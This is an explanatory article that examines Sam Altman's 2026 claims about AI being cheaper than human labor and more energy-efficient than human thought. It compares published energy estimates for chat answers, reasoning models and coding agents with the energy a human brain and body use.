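# Sam Altman's 2026 claims that AI is cheaper than human labor and could run OpenAI

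## What did Altman say, and what do his terms mean?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Over two days at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he compared AI with human workers several times. He told the business magazine Forbes India that AI will be cheaper than human labor for writing software, and that AI models already use energy efficiently compared with a person thinking. He also predicted that AI would soon do a chief executive's job better than he does, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*. Some of the coverage summarized these claims as AI work costing less than human work, but Altman's claim about cost was limited to writing software, and his other claims were about energy use and job performance.

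### The briefing in New Delhi

In the Forbes India exchange, which was about whether AI would undercut human labor on the cost of coding, Altman said, "It will absolutely be cheaper." He then complained that people usually make the comparison badly, because they compare the energy a person uses in a moment of thought with all the energy that went into building an AI model. He said people also need a great deal of energy over a whole life to train and run "their body and brain". He added that the models are "already, surprisingly, efficient per token at inference time" compared with "the token a human generates when we think".

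This wording comes from a secondary source, *AI is already far more energy efficient than humans at inference*, a post on the MalwareTips computer-security forum in which a member, Parkinsond, copied two paragraphs of the magazine's text. The widely repeated claim about money rests on only five quoted words, and the journalist paraphrases the question that prompted them.

The most likely date for Altman's Forbes India interview is Thursday 19 February 2026. That day, the Press Trust of India, a news agency, quoted him in New Delhi on jobs, schooling and the Indian market, in Rediff's *Sam Altman Lauds India's AI Adoption Speed*. Those topics closely match later accounts of the interview, but the agency did not quote him on energy or the cost of labor, so the match is only suggestive. The Atlantic's Matteo Wong, in an article that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on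 Humanity* (2026), wrote that Altman spoke to Forbes India "at the same AI summit" where he made his other remarks on energy. RealClearBooks' listing of the article is dated 25 February, so the interview was public by then.

On 20 February, the newspaper Mint reported from a roundtable with Altman that one of its journalists had joined. According to Das (2026), in *India set to benefit as AI costs plunge*, Altman said there that AI "can become absolutely cheaper for India to use at scale". The phrase is close to the one in Forbes India, but Das was writing about what Indian customers will pay for AI, not how its cost compares with that of human labor. The roundtable and the editors' briefing may have been the same event. If so, Altman may have made both points within a few minutes, or two journalists may have understood one answer differently. Forbes India is the only account that ties the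 words to human labor.

Altman repeated the energy argument at an Indian Express event, which *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) dates to Friday 20 February. There he made the more famous remark that training a human takes "20 years of life" and a lot of food (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

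### What else he said that week

At the Indian Express event, Wong reported, Altman accepted that concern about AI's total energy consumption is fair, because "the world is now using so much AI", and he called for a fast move to nuclear, wind and solar power. This is consistent with his claim about efficiency, because total consumption rises whenever the number of answers grows faster than the energy per answer falls.

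Altman was vaguer about employment than the headlines about cost might suggest. He told reporters on 19 February that many jobs would feel "a partial impact", some would change entirely, and new ones would appear. He thought it very hard to say what the best jobs would be in ten years. Hyderabad Mail's *Sam Altman says AI work cheaper than experts*, a summary of the Forbes interview, adds that he cited YouTubers as an example of a new kind of occupation and ranked skill with AI tools above the ability to code.

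According to the same summary, Altman said that AI services cost more to deliver than traditional internet services, and that companies have to find a way to make them profitable. This is compatible with "absolutely cheaper", which compares AI with human labor. Showing a stored web page to one more visitor costs a provider very little, whereas an AI system computes each answer anew. An answer can therefore cost far more than a page view and still cost far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

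Altman repeatedly mentioned India, calling it the fastest-growing market for Codex and relaying a prediction that it would become the largest "pretty quickly". By late May, according to IANS's *Codex weekly active users in India surge 27x so far in 2026* (2026), OpenAI was reporting 27 times as many weekly Codex users in India as at the start of the year, which put the country among the top five. Outlook Business's *Dear Sam Altman, Indian Start-Ups Have A Wishlist For You* reported that, before one of Altman's visits, Indian start-ups complained that OpenAI's prices cancelled out the gain from using AI in place of people. OpenAI has a commercial interest in claiming that AI is cheaper than labor, since it sells the AI, and it was expanding in India at the time through a partnership with the Tata Group.

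### Training, inference, tokens and agents

Altman's claim about energy depends on two technical words, "token" and "inference", and on a contrast with a third, "training".

Training is the one-time computation that builds a model from data. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts well how a text continues. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. All of this takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months, and happens before customers use the model.

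Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer or carry out a task. The numbers inside the model stay fixed during inference. A token is the unit of text that the model takes in and produces. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a few lines of code that check whether a date falls on a weekend. Software first cuts the request into tokens, perhaps twenty of them. The model uses these to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 rounds, and every round uses electricity. Many current models also write out a long stretch of working before the answer. The user may see little or none of it, but those tokens use electricity too, and the provider usually charges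 for them.

"Efficient per token at inference time" therefore refers to the electricity used in one such round, excluding training. Altman considers it unfair to count the energy used to train a model without also counting the energy used to raise a person. Leaving both out means comparing a model producing a token with a person having a thought, and he believes models already do well in that comparison.

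Software counts a model's tokens exactly, but there is no agreed way to divide a person's thinking into tokens. Counting the words a person writes in an hour would give quite a different result from counting the words they think silently. Any figure for the energy of a human token therefore depends on the conversion chosen, and Altman did not offer one in the Forbes India passage.

The last term, agent, does not appear in his answer, but it matters most for the question about coding. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools, such as a file editor or a program that runs tests. In a single turn, between the user's request and the final reply, an agent like Codex might inspect source code, search the history of past software releases, read incident reports, edit a file and run tests. Each step can require a new request to the model. In its account of how Codex works, OpenAI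 gives the example of a task with 30 model requests.

Suppose the weekend check is part of a company's billing system, which is getting dates wrong for unknown reasons. The person typing the request would still see it as a question about dates. But if an agent makes 30 requests and each produces 500 tokens (an invented figure, to show the arithmetic), it writes 15,000 tokens, 75 times as many as the chat answer. It also has to process the code and test results that come back along the way.

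### How the claim changed in the retelling

In the Forbes India passage, Altman called the models "surprisingly efficient, relative to" a person. This most naturally means that they are more efficient than a person, but it could also mean that they are more efficient than one would have guessed. The heading over the forum copy of the passage includes the phrase "far more energy efficient than humans", but the quotation contains neither "far more" nor a number. At the Indian Express event, Altman was even more cautious, saying that AI had "probably" caught up.

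Hyderabad Mail went further, reporting that Altman said models at the inference stage deliver output comparable to that of experts at lower cost, and that AI is already cheaper task by task. This account refers to money instead of the energy in his quoted words, tasks instead of tokens, human experts in general instead of coders, and the present instead of the future. The article attributes these claims to Altman without quoting a sentence of his. The available quotations do not support them, though he may have said something similar at the briefing, since the surviving passage is only two paragraphs long.

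The original is partly to blame, because Forbes India joined the two halves of the answer with the word "arguing", so the point about energy reads as Altman's reason for the point about money. That reason is weak because electricity is only one of several costs behind a token, along with chips, buildings, staff and any profit for the provider. The link between energy and cost is even weaker for humans, because wages do not depend on how many calories an employee burns while thinking. A model could therefore use more energy than a programmer and still be much cheaper, or use less and cost more.

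### Three claims to test

Once the quotations stand apart from the headlines, they leave three separate quantities.

Altman spoke to Forbes India about energy per token, and he used the present tense. An engineer can measure a model's energy per token by dividing the electricity a group of chips uses by the number of tokens it produces in the same period. Calculating the figure for a human requires the conversion described above.

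Energy per task is closer to what he said the next day, when he took as his unit the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question, once its model is trained, against the energy a person needs. In its simplest form:

energy per task = energy per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

Increases in the other two terms can outweigh a saving in the first. If the agent in the billing example ran on a model that needed a tenth of the energy per token, its 15,000 tokens would still use 7.5 times as much electricity as the 200-token chat answer. A full count also includes the power used to cool the data center and run the agent's tools.

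The question about coding costs concerned money per task. This has the same structure as energy per task, with the price of a token in place of its energy, and measurements show that the price per token can be a poor guide to the total. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, from Nous Research, compared closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models generally cost less per token, but they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens for the same job, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions of fact, so some of them cost more per question. A model that charges half the price per token but needs three times the tokens costs 50% more per task. The models in that comparison are now old, but the same calculation applies to any pair.

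The price of tokens does not include the salary of the person who describes the job, checks the result and deals with failed attempts. OpenAI takes the same view in *Building abundant intelligence*, where it wrote to customers that people do not buy tokens for their own sake and that the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", including retries, oversight and errors. By that standard, Altman's remark about tokens cannot settle whether AI is cheaper than a programmer, even if the remark is correct.

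Altman said "will" but gave no date in the quoted answer, so a company's current bills can make his forecast look more or less likely but can't refute it. Hyderabad Mail's version, in which AI is already the cheaper worker, is easier to refute because a company that has paid for the same piece of work both ways can check it against its own accounts.

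## How much energy does an AI system use to do a task?

A typical chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about two minutes. Estimates for a coding agent working on a software problem range from about 40 Wh to more than 800. Most of that gap comes from the number of tokens, but the energy per token also varies widely. On one server running one model, researchers measured averages from about 1 to 58 joules per output token (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules), so Altman's phrase "efficient per token" does not correspond to a single figure.

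### Where the electricity goes

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The GPUs first read the prompt, a phase called prefill. Every token of the prompt is already known, so the chips can process them at the same time, and the main limit is how fast they calculate. The GPUs then write the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's numbers from memory again, along with stored results for all the text so far. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) describes this movement of data as a major source of energy use. When a server has few users, memory speed often limits decoding more than calculation speed does. An output token therefore usually takes more electricity than an input token.

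Providers reduce that energy use by batching. A server that handles twenty conversations together can fetch the model's numbers once and use them to produce a token for each. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving on a server with two GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. When the load rose from 1 chat request per second to 16, output rose from 401 tokens per second to 1,494, while the GPUs' power draw rose only from 662 watts to 802. Energy per token for the whole server fell from about 3 joules to 0.9. Memory limits how many conversations a server can batch, because it must hold stored results for each one, and long conversations leave room for fewer others.

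Those stored results, known as the key-value cache, can also save work between requests. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model after every step, with one more tool result at the end. If the provider has kept the cache, the model does not need to process the old text again. Tokens handled this way are called cached input. They use much less energy than fresh input, but they still use some because the chips have to read the stored results.

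The GPUs account for only part of the total. In Luo and colleagues' tests, meters on the GPUs alone missed 41–45% of the server's electricity, which went to ordinary processors, fans and losses in power conversion. Providers also keep spare machines running for surges in demand. Uptime Intelligence warns in its *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) that published benchmarks often assume busy machines, whereas a company running its own may leave them idle for long periods. The data center also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of the building's total electricity to the amount that reaches the computers. Google's data centers average 1.09, while Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses 1.45 for an average American data center.

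Putting these together extends the earlier formula for energy per task:

energy per task = data-center overhead × the sum, over all attempts, of (fresh input tokens × energy per fresh token + cached tokens × energy per cached token + output tokens × energy per output token)

The three rates are averages for a particular model on particular machines at a particular load, and they have to include the energy used by the rest of the server and during its idle time. They can vary widely between models. Yang and Armour found that one model used 23 times as much energy as another to write almost the same number of tokens on the same graphics card.

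### Published figures for a chat answer

Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say which model he meant, how long the average query was, or whether the figure covered idle machines and cooling. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the disclosure but noted that many details were missing.

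Two months later, Google published a far more detailed figure in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers metered the power supplies of the machines that run the Gemini chatbot and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the host computers' processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-center overhead used 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, the user's device and the networks outside Google's data centers.

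Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for a single model. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the one that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore doesn't show the small share of prompts that use a disproportionate amount of energy. Google also did not say how many tokens its median prompt involved, so outsiders can't convert 0.24 Wh to a figure per token.

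*How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published in 2025 by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a query to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, used 0.3 Wh. It assumes about 500 tokens of output and fewer than 100 of input, which works out to roughly 2 joules per output token. An older, widely quoted estimate was ten times higher, which Epoch AI attributed to less efficient models and hardware and to an overestimated token count. Epoch AI considered even 0.3 Wh pessimistic for ordinary chat, but warned that queries with long inputs or to reasoning models could use substantially more.

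Microsoft researchers reached almost the same number in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, published in Joule in 2026. Based on how many tokens a server can produce per second, they estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient commercial use, with half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. A 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation had to rely on open-weight models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not share useful numbers. According to Willison, it found that a response from the smallest Llama 3.1 model used 114 joules (0.03 Wh) and one from the largest used 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh), nearly 60 times as much.

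The estimates near 0.3 Wh are decent evidence of how much energy chatbots used to answer short text prompts in 2025. Only Google metered a working commercial service and stated what the measurement included. Altman's figure is plausible because the others are close to it, and it would be hard to judge without them.

### Reasoning models

Yang and Armour measured how much more energy a model uses on a task when it reasons, which means writing out its working before it answers. They ran 86 open-weight models on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use. If a model's reasoning could be switched on or off, they tested it both ways on the same hardware. Across 44 such pairs, reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average.

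Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for strong high-school students, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh. Those figures cover only the GPUs. Google's results suggest that the whole service uses about 1.7 times as much, or roughly 2.6 to 85 Wh. Models that used more energy did not always score much higher. In each of three hardware classes, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the best overall score while using at most a quarter of the energy.

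Luo and colleagues found that reasoning increased energy use almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens. With reasoning on, their model wrote 75% more tokens per AIME problem and energy use rose from about 50 Wh to 87 Wh, while energy per token barely changed. In Yang and Armour's tests, however, tokens late in a long answer needed 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. Batching, in which a server processes several requests together, probably explains the difference. Long answers fill the memory and shrink the batch, so each token takes more energy on a busy server. This could not happen in Luo and colleagues' reasoning tests, which ran one request at a time.

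### Coding agents

Running a model as an agent increases token use far more than reasoning does. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most were input tokens, because an agent resends its full history with every request.

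The billing-system job from the previous section, in which the agent made 30 requests and wrote 500 tokens each time, shows how this turns into watt-hours. Suppose the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, about what Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found in Anthropic's Claude Code before he typed anything. Suppose also that each tool result adds 1,000 tokens. The text the model has to take into account then grows by 1,500 tokens per request and exceeds 60,000 tokens by the thirtieth.

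Couch also derived energy rates for each kind of token from an Epoch AI estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens. He assumed that energy use is proportional to Anthropic's prices, under which an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token and a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. The Epoch AI estimate covers a whole query, including data-center overhead, so the example does not add overhead again.

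| Kind of token | Number of tokens | Wh per million tokens | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh input | 49,000 | 390 | 19 |
| Cached input | 1,203,500 | 39 | 47 |
| Output | 15,000 | 1,950 | 29 |
| Total | 1,267,500 | | 95 |

The run uses about 95 Wh, or about 320 times as much as a 0.3 Wh chat answer. It involves about 2,000 times as many tokens as Epoch AI's typical query, but most of them are cached and take little energy to process. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation from scratch 30 times, and the run would use closer to 520 Wh.

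The energy rates are the weakest part of this calculation. Couch calls his own estimate "napkin math", and prices reflect business strategy as well as electricity. If a cached token needed 1% of the energy of a fresh one, the run would use 53 Wh, and at 25% it would use 166 Wh. Using the rates Couch derived for a 10,000-token prompt would roughly halve the total. As a check, he scaled his own energy use per dollar up to Anthropic's revenue and got about 85 megawatts for all its inference, close to a rough outside estimate of more than 80.

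Estimates based on logs from real work are similar. Couch's median session made 24 requests and used 592,439 tokens, which he converted to 41 Wh. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026), the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather made the same conversion for eight weeks of heavier use. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96% were cached input and 0.4% were output. He estimated that this used 170 kWh in total (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt. His median session, which often involved several agents at once, used about 600 Wh. The token counts are exact, but Hausfather had to take his energy rates from other sources, including Couch, so the two estimates are not independent.

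Luo and colleagues metered the electricity their agent used to attempt 50 SWE-bench problems. Each problem took about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), nearly 2,800 times as much as a chat answer. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, so each problem took about 35 minutes. The server worked on one problem at a time, so when the agent stopped to run tests, the GPUs were almost idle while the rest of the machine kept drawing power. This is why the server used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as when it was busy with chat.

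A commercial provider would fill those gaps with other customers' requests, so 830 Wh is probably too high for a similar model in a large data center. The Microsoft researchers found that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. If the same correction applied to agents, 830 Wh would become roughly 40 to 210 Wh, which includes both Couch's median session and Hausfather's average prompt. The models and tasks differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the evidence still seems to support a range of tens to hundreds of watt-hours for a substantial coding task.

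Failed attempts can raise a task's energy use well above that of a single run. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which unsuccessful attempts used four times the resources of successful ones. At that ratio, one failure before a success would raise the billing example from 95 Wh to about 480 Wh. Bai and colleagues found that, across four runs at the same problem, the run using the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run using the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The runs with high token use were no more accurate than those with moderate use, and they tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

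Using fewer tokens does not reliably reduce cost or energy use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens from tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares several coding agents and reports that the one with the fewest total tokens used the most energy. That agent also had the fewest cached tokens, which are the cheapest kind.

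### Adding a share of training

All of these figures for chat answers and agents leave out the energy used to train the model. Including it would mean dividing that energy by the amount of work the model does before its developer retires it, but developers rarely publish the training energy and treat the amount of work as a trade secret.

One of the few public starting points for estimating training energy is the model card, or technical description, of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, cites its training total of 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If all of this came from electricity at the American average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, training used about 33 million kilowatt-hours. If the model writes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime and the training energy is divided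 equally among them, a 500-token answer's share would be 0.17 Wh, which adds more than half to the 0.3 Wh for a chat answer. The agent in the billing example wrote 15,000 tokens, so its share would add 5 Wh to its 95 Wh.

The lifetime token total is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the total were 10 trillion tokens, the same 500-token answer's share of the training energy would be 1.7 Wh, several times the energy used to produce the answer. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the share would be a negligible 0.017 Wh. Watershed's researchers faced the same uncertainty when they considered a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training made up 32% to 56% of that company's AI emissions, depending on the assumed number of lifetime tokens.

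Developers run many experiments and abandon many models before finishing one, and the energy this takes could also count as training. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch AI updated in July 2026, that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three companies, including OpenAI. Multiplying the training energy in the Llama example by four would raise training's share of a 500-token answer from 0.17 Wh to about 0.7 Wh. That is probably too high, since later models benefit from the same experiments.

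Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development. This is about twice the 2025 figures for inference alone. The models and messages differ, so the difference doesn't precisely measure training's share. But it suggests that leaving out training changes the estimate for a heavily used chatbot by roughly a factor of two, far less than the difference in energy use between a chat answer and an agent run.

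### What OpenAI has disclosed

For OpenAI's models, researchers still cite the company figure Altman gave in June 2025, 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. That figure predates OpenAI's current models and comes from a time when far fewer people used agents. Converting it into energy per token requires guessing how long the average query was. Altman gave no new measurement in his New Delhi remarks eight months later.

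OpenAI is not unusual in this. Hausfather notes that Anthropic has published no figures per prompt or per token. As of August 2026, according to the Watershed paper, the disclosures needed for precise accounting "largely do not yet exist, especially for frontier models". The paper includes a request that developers disclose each model's electricity use per token, its training emissions and the overhead of the data centers that run it.

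Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's energy use from similar open models. Sustainable AI Group tests open-weight models on known hardware, finds the ones whose observed performance is closest to the closed model's, and uses their power measurements to estimate a range. A good match can narrow the range, but it doesn't show how many requests OpenAI processes together or how many of its machines are idle. Developers who pay OpenAI by the token can see how many tokens a job used, but only OpenAI can say how much electricity each token took.

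## Does a person use more energy than AI for the same task?

For a short piece of writing, a person uses far more energy than a chatbot, even if only the brain's energy counts. For a coding agent, the comparison depends on how long the job would have taken a person. The billing-system run from the previous section used 95 Wh, about as much as a human body uses in an hour or a brain in almost five. Both the body and brain figures include energy the person would have used anyway. If only the extra energy used for thinking counts, the human figure is close to zero and AI uses more on almost any task.

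### The brain and the body

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 0.5 kWh a day. A resting adult body, including the brain, uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2.4 kWh a day.

*The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) describes the brain's power use as almost constant from rest to decision-making. The energy a person uses for a desk task is therefore roughly a fixed wattage multiplied by the time the task takes, so a slow worker uses more energy than a fast one. The brain uses 0.33 Wh per minute, about the same as one AI chat answer.

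### Energy per token

Altman's claim to Forbes India was about tokens, so comparing people with AI requires an estimate of how fast people produce them. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 words an hour, or about 1,330 tokens. In that hour the brain uses 72,000 joules, or 54 joules per token, and the whole body uses 270 joules per token. Epoch AI's estimate for a typical chat answer is about 2 joules per token. On these numbers, the model uses about 1/25 as much energy per token as the brain and 1/125 as much as the whole body.

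Estimates from 2026 are similar. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that an output token uses 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh, or 0.36 to 7.2 joules, depending on model size. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per token for a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), though its formula covers only the processing of tokens. *Token Arena* (2026) gives a much higher 0.1 to 1 Wh per token, which would make AI less efficient than the human body. The unit should almost certainly be joules, because a 500-token answer would otherwise use at least 50 Wh, and Google measured 0.24 Wh for its median prompt.

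The human rate is much less certain. Some researchers assume that a writer produces only 300 words an hour, which raises the brain's figure to 180 joules per token. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) instead used a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute and got about 6 joules per word for the brain, or 4.5 per token if a token is three quarters of a word. At that rate, the model still uses less energy per token than the brain, but only by about a factor of two.

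Altman seemed to be talking about silent thought. If people think silently at about the speed of speech, his claim is true for a busy chat server but not for every server. Luo and colleagues' machine used 58 joules per output token when it ran a single agent, 13 times what the brain uses per token at speaking speed.

Olin-Ammentorp, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared his estimate with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-center chips. The models used clearly less energy per word. He considered the objection that the brain also handles seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive while a person talks, but argued that these processes belong in the total because they are not optional.

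He also compared the energy each uses per operation, and the brain used less. He estimated that it performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations (signals passed from one nerve cell to another) per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips he surveyed fell below the lower figure. A model can still use less energy per word because it performs far fewer operations. By his numbers, a brain performs at least 20 trillion operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 0.14 trillion for a token.

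The model's advantage per word also depends on batching, whereas a brain is efficient with a single conversation.

### How much work an agent has to replace

The per-token figures give a first estimate of when AI stops saving energy. At about 2 joules per token, a model uses more energy than a person's brain if it produces more than 33,000 tokens for each hour of human work it replaces, and more than the whole body if it produces more than 167,000.

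Those limits are too strict for agents, because most of an agent's tokens are cached input. The billing run averaged only 0.27 joules per token. At that rate, the limit for each hour of human work rises to about 270,000 tokens if we count only the brain's energy, and 1.3 million if we count the whole body's. If the run saves a programmer an hour, it is well over the brain limit and slightly under the body limit.

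Dividing the AI's watt-hours by 20 or by 100 is simpler than counting tokens. It gives the number of hours a person would have to spend on the task to use as much energy as the AI.

| AI task | Energy (Wh) | Equal to a brain working for | Equal to a body working for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short chat answer | 0.3 | 54 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Couch's median coding session | 41 | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
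| Billing-system example | 95 | 4 hours 45 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Hausfather's average prompt | 150 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues' software problem | 830 | 41 hours 30 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Few people could write a useful 500-token answer in 54 seconds, so the chatbot uses far less energy for that task. By either measure, an agent that uses 150 Wh consumes more energy than a programmer who would have made the same fix in 20 minutes, but less than a person who would have taken two days to produce the same analysis.

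*TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy estimates, puts a full day of coding with agents at 2,150 Wh, the midpoint between the daily totals of two heavy users, Couch (1,300 Wh) and Hausfather (3,000 Wh). A human body running at 100 watts uses that much energy in 21.5 hours, so the agents would have to replace nearly three eight-hour days of human work to use no more energy than a person. Neither man estimated how long the same work would have taken him by hand. Both men were also working on those days, so the agents' electricity was in addition to the energy their own bodies used.

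An AI agent can finish a task much faster than a person and still use more energy. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.6% less time than people on the same work tasks. At that rate, an agent would need 11.4% of an hour for a task that takes a person a full hour. A server like Luo and colleagues', which drew 1,406 watts, would use 160 Wh in that time, while the person's body would use 100 Wh over the hour.

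### The "20 years of life" argument

At the Indian Express event in February 2026, Anant Goenka, executive director of the newspaper's parent group, asked Altman about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Altman repeated his complaint that people count the energy used to train a model but not the energy used to train a person, which he said takes 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. He also included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

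Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI has caught up with people on energy efficiency if human evolution is counted. The longer quotation in Outlook Business suggests that "measured that way" instead refers to comparing one answer from a trained model with one from a person, leaving out both the model's training and the person's upbringing. He mentioned the 20 years of upbringing to explain why both should be left out.

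A body running at 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) over a 20-year upbringing, or a little less because children are small. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which equals about 73 upbringings. The previous section's estimate for Llama 3.3 70B, 33,000 MWh, equals about 1,900. Olin-Ammentorp calculated that 25 years of human life take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

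Training a person therefore takes much less energy than training a large model. But millions of people can use the same model at once, while each person's education serves mainly that person's own work. If 100 million people used Llama 3.3 70B, each user's share of the training energy would be 0.33 kWh, about what a human body uses in three hours.

A 40-year career of 220 eight-hour days a year has 70,400 working hours, so spreading the 17.5 MWh for upbringing over it adds about 250 Wh to each hour. For the writer producing 1,000 words an hour, this is another 670 joules per token, for a total of about 940. Training adds 1.2 joules per token for the model, based on the previous section's central guess, for a total of 3.4. Including upbringing and training raises the model's advantage over the body from 125 times to about 280. If the model wrote only a tenth as many tokens before its developer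 retired it, the advantage would fall to about 65 times.

Altman was right that counting a model's training but not a person's upbringing unfairly tilts the comparison against AI. If the model is heavily used, counting both can favor AI more than leaving both out.

Including evolution doesn't help Altman's case. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, computers are products of the same human history. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so every ancestor who contributed to a programmer's knowledge also contributed to the model's. At best, evolution adds the same amount of energy to both sides and cancels out, so there is no reason to include it.

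### Would the person have used the energy anyway?

Doing a task adds very little to the energy a person uses. A programmer who hands the task to an AI agent still uses the body's 100 watts, including the brain's 20, and almost all of the agent's electricity is extra. The body's 100 watts should therefore not count as a saving when estimating whether the agent raises or lowers total energy use.

Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) give the fullest reply in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They argued that an employer who hires someone is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life", and that a salary supports the whole person, not just the calories burned while typing. They argued that the environmental impact of an hour's work should likewise include a share of the impact of supporting the worker.

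A company that cuts a job stops paying the salary, but the former employee still uses energy to heat a home and cook dinner. Ren and colleagues' method gives a reasonable estimate of the resources behind an hour of human work, but it does not predict how much energy replacing that hour would save.

AI can reduce the energy used by a worker's equipment. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that a laptop draws 75 watts. At that rate, a writer who needs 50 minutes for a 250-word page uses about 62 Wh on the laptop alone, enough for 200 chat answers. If the chatbot's help lets the writer turn the laptop off 50 minutes earlier, AI saves electricity even without counting the energy the writer's body uses.

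A worker's office space uses more energy than the worker's body. *MADP* (2026), which describes an AI system for processing invoices, assumes that a commercial office uses 160 kWh per square meter per year and that each worker has 10 square meters. Over 220 working days of eight hours, this comes to about 900 Wh per working hour, nine times what the worker's body uses. The same paper assumes 0.75 Wh for an AI query, including cooling, which is about what that office space uses in three seconds of working time. A company saves the office energy only if it gives up the space, and the system in the paper still has people check its work.

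### Food, electricity and the worth of a person

A watt-hour of food isn't equivalent to a watt-hour of electricity, which can run almost any machine. Power stations that burn gas or coal lose much of the fuel's energy when they generate electricity. In rich countries, farming, processing, refrigerating and cooking food takes several times the energy the food contains.

AI still uses less energy than a person when both supply chains are traced back to fuel. If a power station is 40% efficient and each unit of food energy takes another five units to produce and deliver, the model's 2 joules per token become about 5 and the body's 270 become about 1,600. AI's advantage then grows from 125 times to 300. These assumptions are only illustrative, but the food chain would have to be unusually efficient to reverse the result. However, the person would eat that food whether or not they wrote the page.

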